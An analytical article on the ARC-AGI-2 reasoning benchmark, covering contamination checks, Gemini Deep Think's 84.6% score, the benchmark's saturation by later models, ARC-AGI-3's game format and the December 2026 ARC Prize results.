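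ARC Prize routinely compares a system's scores on the public and semi-private sets. It calibrated the two sets closely for ARC-AGI-2, and it accepts an open-source submission only if the scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. For ARC-AGI-1 it allows 10 points, because the public tasks in that version are easier. If models generally do better on the public set and the gap then starts to shrink, ARC Prize treats this as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are leaking.

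With only 120 tasks in each set, 3 points is a very tight limit. For a system that scores about 84.6% on both, the standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points, so an uncontaminated system would exceed the limit by chance about half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty removes some of this variation, but a gap would still have to reach 8 or 9 points to be good evidence against a single system.

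Poetiq's refinement system scored above 60% on the public set in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), and ARC Prize later verified a version of it at 54%. The gap is at least 6 points, about one standard error at this level, and the two results may have used different combinations of models. Poetiq said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but the companies behind the underlying models might have trained those models on them.

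The Decoder also reports Poetiq's observation that many models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, and suggests contamination as the likely cause. For ARC-AGI-1, the gap doesn't imply contamination, since the public tasks are easier anyway.

Even this rough check isn't possible for Deep Think from Google's figures, which include only the semi-private score. A public score near 84.6% would make heavy training on the public evaluation tasks unlikely. We still couldn't tell from it whether the model had trained on generated puzzles, because that training would raise both scores.

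Vahdati and colleagues propose measuring how much a system's score falls from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, because they say they can't tell real gains in reasoning from contamination within one version. In their view, leading models have narrowed that drop only by spending orders of magnitude more. Deep Think doesn't fit that description, since its score fell from 96.0% to 84.6% while its cost per task less than doubled, from $7.17 to $13.62. But the two versions share a format and many ideas, so practice on generated puzzles could easily have helped with both.

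### Replacing the digits with symbols

Another check changes how the puzzle looks without changing its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced each digit with a symbol: 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, 2 an ampersand, and so on. The test grid from the invented puzzle with the red and green corners would change like this:

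```
[[2,0,0],[0,0,1],[0,0,0]]   becomes   [[&,!,!],[!,!,?],[!,!,!]]
```

The digits only stand for colours, so a solver that relied purely on the pattern should do equally well on both forms. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at medium effort, both forms of all the public evaluation tasks and ran each test twice.

| Public evaluation set | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
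| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On average, the model lost 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points, about a third of its score, on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 drop is more than four standard errors, even if one treats the two forms as separate sets of tasks. By the same method, the ARC-AGI-2 drop is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be partly luck.

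Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and conclude that models like GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks. This is plausible, but there are two other explanations. Training data contains many grids of numbers, in code and spreadsheets, and almost no grids of punctuation marks, so a model that was never trained on ARC might struggle with the symbols too. Digits also have an order that models use and symbols lack. In one puzzle from a related benchmark, ConceptARC, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. That rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer.

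Such shortcuts were common. The researchers collected written rules from models and people for all 480 ConceptARC tasks. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. (They couldn't classify about 19% of the people's rules, so the true human figure may be higher.)

Shuffling the digits would be a cleaner test than replacing them with symbols. If 3 became 7 and 6 became 1, the grids would still look ordinary, but remembering which digit means which colour wouldn't help. A lower score on shuffled digits would strongly suggest that the model had relied on familiarity with ARC's own numbering. Neither test can detect practice with the rules, because a model that has learned many ways for shapes to fall, grow or reflect can use them whatever the cells are called.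 When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-5.2 kept about two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score, so most of its ability didn't depend on the digits. The experiment didn't include a Gemini model.

### New puzzles by other authors

The most direct way to test whether a model has practiced this kind of puzzle is to give it new ones that ARC Prize didn't write. Beger, Yi and Mitchell made 50 such tasks by hand for their paper *PotARCin* and called the set P-ARC. They tested five models on P-ARC and on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, running each set twice and allowing one attempt per test input.

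| Model | ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | P-ARC | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% | 53.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% | 48.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% | 46.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost certainly the model inside the February Deep Think, lost about half its score on the new tasks. Contamination can't explain all of the drop, because the new tasks are also harder. The researchers' impression is that their difficulty falls between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They showed each task to a few colleagues and kept it if at least one solved it, so there is no human average for comparing the sets. They also ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at High effort with two attempts, and nobody has published its P-ARC score under those conditions.

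The change in the models' order is harder to explain by difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 8 points on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks but trailed it by 19 on P-ARC. We would expect this if Gemini's advantage on ARC-AGI-2 came partly from practice on puzzles in ARC Prize's style. But the reversal is only weak evidence of such practice, because 19 points is only about two standard errors with 50 tasks, and Claude used roughly twice as many tokens as Gemini on P-ARC.

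Beger and colleagues also asked the models to write a program that carries out each puzzle's rule, and tested the programs on many further grids. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in 89% of the grids correctly and wrote a correct program for 79% of the tasks. On P-ARC, it filled in 45% of the grids correctly but wrote a correct program for only 12% of the tasks. So for most of the new puzzles it solved, it didn't write a program that worked in general. Harder puzzles may be part of the reason, but Gemini may also have learned from the public RE-ARC collection, which includes programs that solve the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

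## What became of ARC-AGI-2 as a benchmark

Deep Think had the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2 for ten weeks, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat it by half a task in April 2026. By September a newer OpenAI model had scored 95%, and the benchmark was no longer useful for ranking the strongest systems. The yearly competition stayed difficult for longer because its rules exclude the commercial models at the top of the leaderboard.

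### Why 84.6% wasn't close to winning the Grand Prize

Deep Think's accuracy was half a task short of the 85% threshold for the $700,000 Grand Prize. But the prize had other conditions, which Chollet and colleagues set out in the 2025 competition rules, and Deep Think met none of them.

| Condition | Deep Think in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 85% on the private set | 84.6% on the semi-private set; ARC Prize never ran it on the private one |
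| Code and methods that anyone may reuse | Google kept both secret |
| No internet connection during the test | Ran only on Google's servers |
| About $50 of computing for the whole run | About $1,634 |
| Entry during the yearly competition | The 2025 competition had closed in November, and the next opened on 25 March |

Sources disagree about how many tasks the $50 has to cover. The ARC Prize Foundation gives 120 on its leaderboard, or $0.42 per task. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a competition run as covering the semi-private and private sets together, or $0.21 per task, which is close to the reported $0.20 for the 2025 winner. The 2025 rules also mention about $2.50 per task, which matches neither figure. Deep Think's $13.62 per task was more than five times the highest of these limits.

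The rules exist because ARC Prize wants methods that every researcher can use. To win the Grand Prize, an entrant therefore had to reach 85% cheaply and make the method public. In February 2026, the best result under those conditions was still NVARC's 24%.

ARC Prize published Deep Think's scores and costs but no analysis of them. Its *Blog* has no posts between the competition results of December 2025 and the launch of a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 signalled and measured the arrival of AI reasoning "from late 2024 to late 2025". By that account, ARC-AGI-2 had served its main purpose before Deep Think scored 84.6%. The paper also says that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for major innovation were "still well outside our reach".

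### The scores after February

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). It scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its highest reasoning setting, for $1.87 per task. Its lead over Deep Think amounts to about half a task, which is no evidence that it was better at the puzzles, but it did equally well for about a seventh of the cost.

The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's list of results.

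| Date (2026) | System | Score | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 101.5 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 102 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 107 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 111 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 108.5 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 114 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 112.5 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 113 |
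| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 115 |

The dates seem to be each model's release date, because the list has Fable 5 under 9 June, when ARC Prize was still refusing to test it. GPT-5.6 was the first of these models to score above 90%, two weeks before Claude Opus 5. Some entries, such as GPT-6, cover several models in a family but give a single score, presumably the highest.

### Why the top scores barely separate the models

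GPT-6.2 failed the equivalent of 5 tasks. Its score has a standard error of 1.8 points and a Wilson confidence interval of about 91% to 98%. ARC Prize's list has eight entries above 91% dated September to November, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them fall inside that interval.

GPT-6.2 leads Claude Opus 5 by 5.4 points, a large gap for this group. Assuming the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, so two equally good models would differ by at least 5.4 points about one time in ten. GPT-6.2's 3.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 is only about one standard error.

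Comparing results task by task would help only a little. GPT-6.2 solved two more tasks than Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if those were the only two tasks on which their results differed, two equally good models would show a 2–0 split in one direction or the other half the time.

ARC-AGI-2 will probably follow the same course as ARC-AGI-1. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from three companies, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no entry scores higher. The ten include GPT-6.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Most likely, the last task or two contain a mistake or an ambiguity, and every strong model gives the same reasonable answer, which doesn't match the official one. ARC-AGI-2 may have a similar ceiling, and if it is near 96%, the leading models have already reached it.

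### Where the test is still useful

ARC-AGI-2 scores vary much more among cheaper and smaller models. In October and November 2026, they ranged from 1.9% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to 81.7% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. The first Inkling Small had scored 40.1% in July, so the test showed a very large improvement in just over three months.

ARC-AGI-2 can even be more informative about these models than its successor, on which many of them score close to zero.

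| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Small differences in score are still meaningless because the standard error is about 4.5 points in the middle of the scale, where it is largest. The test therefore can't rank the bottom three models in the table, but it clearly separates them from the top two.

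The benchmark also remains difficult for systems with limited data or computing power. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that starts with no prior training and learns only from the puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark unsaturated as a test of learning from few examples, if one excludes large language models and systems trained on masses of synthetic puzzles. Such a test is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a competition between commercial models is.

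Case and Danger's program uses no neural network and instead searches for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 16 of the 120 public tasks (13.33%) at a cost of $0.000035 per task, though it might score lower on unpublished tasks. A system this cheap can still improve a lot before ARC-AGI-2 becomes too easy for it.

### Did Deep Think end the benchmark's usefulness?

ARC Prize was working on ARC-AGI-3 well before the Deep Think result. It previewed the benchmark in July 2025, about two months after OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In January 2026, a month before the Deep Think result, Chollet and colleagues already regarded the remaining gap in accuracy as mainly an engineering matter. ARC-AGI-3 came out 41 days after the result. To make it, ARC Prize had set up a game studio, written a new game engine and tested the games on about 500 people, which can't have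 happened in six weeks.

ARC-AGI-2 also continued to measure progress among the leading models after February. GPT-6.2's score in November was 11.2 points higher than Deep Think's in February, a gap of about three standard errors, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The benchmark became saturated around July, when GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%. No leading model has since beaten that score by more than chance could explain.

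Deep Think's score shortened the time people could expect ARC-AGI-2 to remain useful. In December 2025 the best verified score was 54%, which left room for several more generations of models to improve. At 84.6%, only about 18 tasks remained unsolved, and one more large improvement would solve them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two sets of scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so trying moves at random lowers the score. The new format also makes puzzles generated in the old one less useful for preparation.

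The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5, which had just overtaken Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, scored 0.43%. In September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, one point below GPT-5.5, but 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize may have tested the two models under different conditions, which could account for some of the gap. Still, a score in the mid-80s on ARC-AGI-2 seems to reveal little about how a model will handle ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

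Much of the later rise came from giving models a better memory. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the tripling to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize then added a second setup, the provider adapter, which lets each model use its own maker's versions of such features.

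ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. At low reasoning effort the difference was larger, 17.5% against 98.0%. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
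| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's model ranks first on the standard scores, while OpenAI's ranks first on the adapter scores. ARC Prize publishes both because the standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what customers could get from each company's product. The same ambiguity between model and product affects Deep Think's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

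With the adapter, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in less than eight months, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 took about a year and a half to reach 95%. Scores in the standard setup can still improve somewhat, but a new format alone evidently doesn't keep a benchmark difficult for long.

### The competition results of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, or 109.5 tasks. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. The research company Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

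Chen's system scored 6.7 points higher than Deep Think on an equally difficult set, but that lead is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. The difference in cost is much clearer, since Chen's system did at least roughly as well on a budget of at most 42 cents per task as Deep Think had done for $13.62 ten months earlier.

Because the score comes from the private set, it also shows that a system can get above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 without having seen the test tasks. The system may still have practiced on generated puzzles.

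Better open models probably explain most of the rise from 24% to 91%. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's provisional leaderboard. Case and Danger scored 31.53% there by combining their search program with NVARC's 2025 system. New methods without a strong modern model therefore brought gains of perhaps 10 points, rather than 60. The competition's two Kaggle tracks also attracted 8,466 teams, up from the 1,455 that ARC Prize counted in the single track of 2025.

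EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) correctly calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, but ARC Prize had changed what the term meant. Until 2025 a team had to reach 85% to win the Grand Prize. For 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, ARC Prize promised the top prize to the best eligible entry, whatever its score.

| | Terms before the competition | Reported outcome |
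|---|---|---|
| First place | $425,000, guaranteed | About $450,000 to Chen, including paper awards |
| Passing 85% | $200,000 to the first eligible entry | $150,000, which four teams shared |

ARC Prize must have changed at least the bonus. It may have changed the first prize too, because $425,000 plus a quarter of $150,000 is $462,500, which is more than the reported total even without any paper awards.

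### How one of the top systems worked

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the semi-private set. The system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, inside OpenAI's coding-agent software, Codex.

Several agents work on each puzzle independently. Each one writes a program that turns input grids into output grids and tests it in its own workspace. For the invented puzzle with the red and green corners, a successful program could look like this:

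```
def solve(grid):
    # find the blue cell
    r, c = next((r, c) for r in range(3)
                for c in range(3) if grid[r][c] == 1)
    for i in range(3):
        if grid[0][0] == 2:   # red corner: fill the row
            grid[r][i] = 1
        else:                 # green corner: fill the column
            grid[i][c] = 1
    return grid
```

A program that didn't check the corner would fail on the second example, showing the agent that the rule needed revision. After the agents finish, a component called the refiner inspects their solutions and can correct the proposed grids. This is useful when two programs fit all the examples but produce different grids for the test input.

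The hard part was fitting all this onto the competition's hardware, four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for twelve hours. If the run covers 240 tasks, the four processors together have an average of three minutes for each. They have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, but the model would need about 350 at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Frieder removed some of the model's experts, the specialised parts of which it uses only a few at a time, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. Even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes at three bits. Further training taught the compressed model to imitate the original, which limits the loss of accuracy.

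Frieder also saved time during the run by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them together, which is quicker than generating them one by one. One submission used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning.

Deep Think and Frieder's system both gain from trying several approaches and combining the results. Frieder published how the system does this and credits its score to many choices working together, none decisive on its own. NVARC's winning 2025 system instead relied on training its model further during the test.

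### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas as well as skill in applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was exploring open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves as subjects for future benchmarks.

Such a benchmark will be harder to score. An ARC-AGI-2 task has only one accepted answer, but an invention may have many good ones, including some the designers never thought of. ARC Prize will have to either find tasks whose solutions are easy to check but hard to think of, or rely on judges, whose decisions are easier to dispute than a cell-by-cell comparison.
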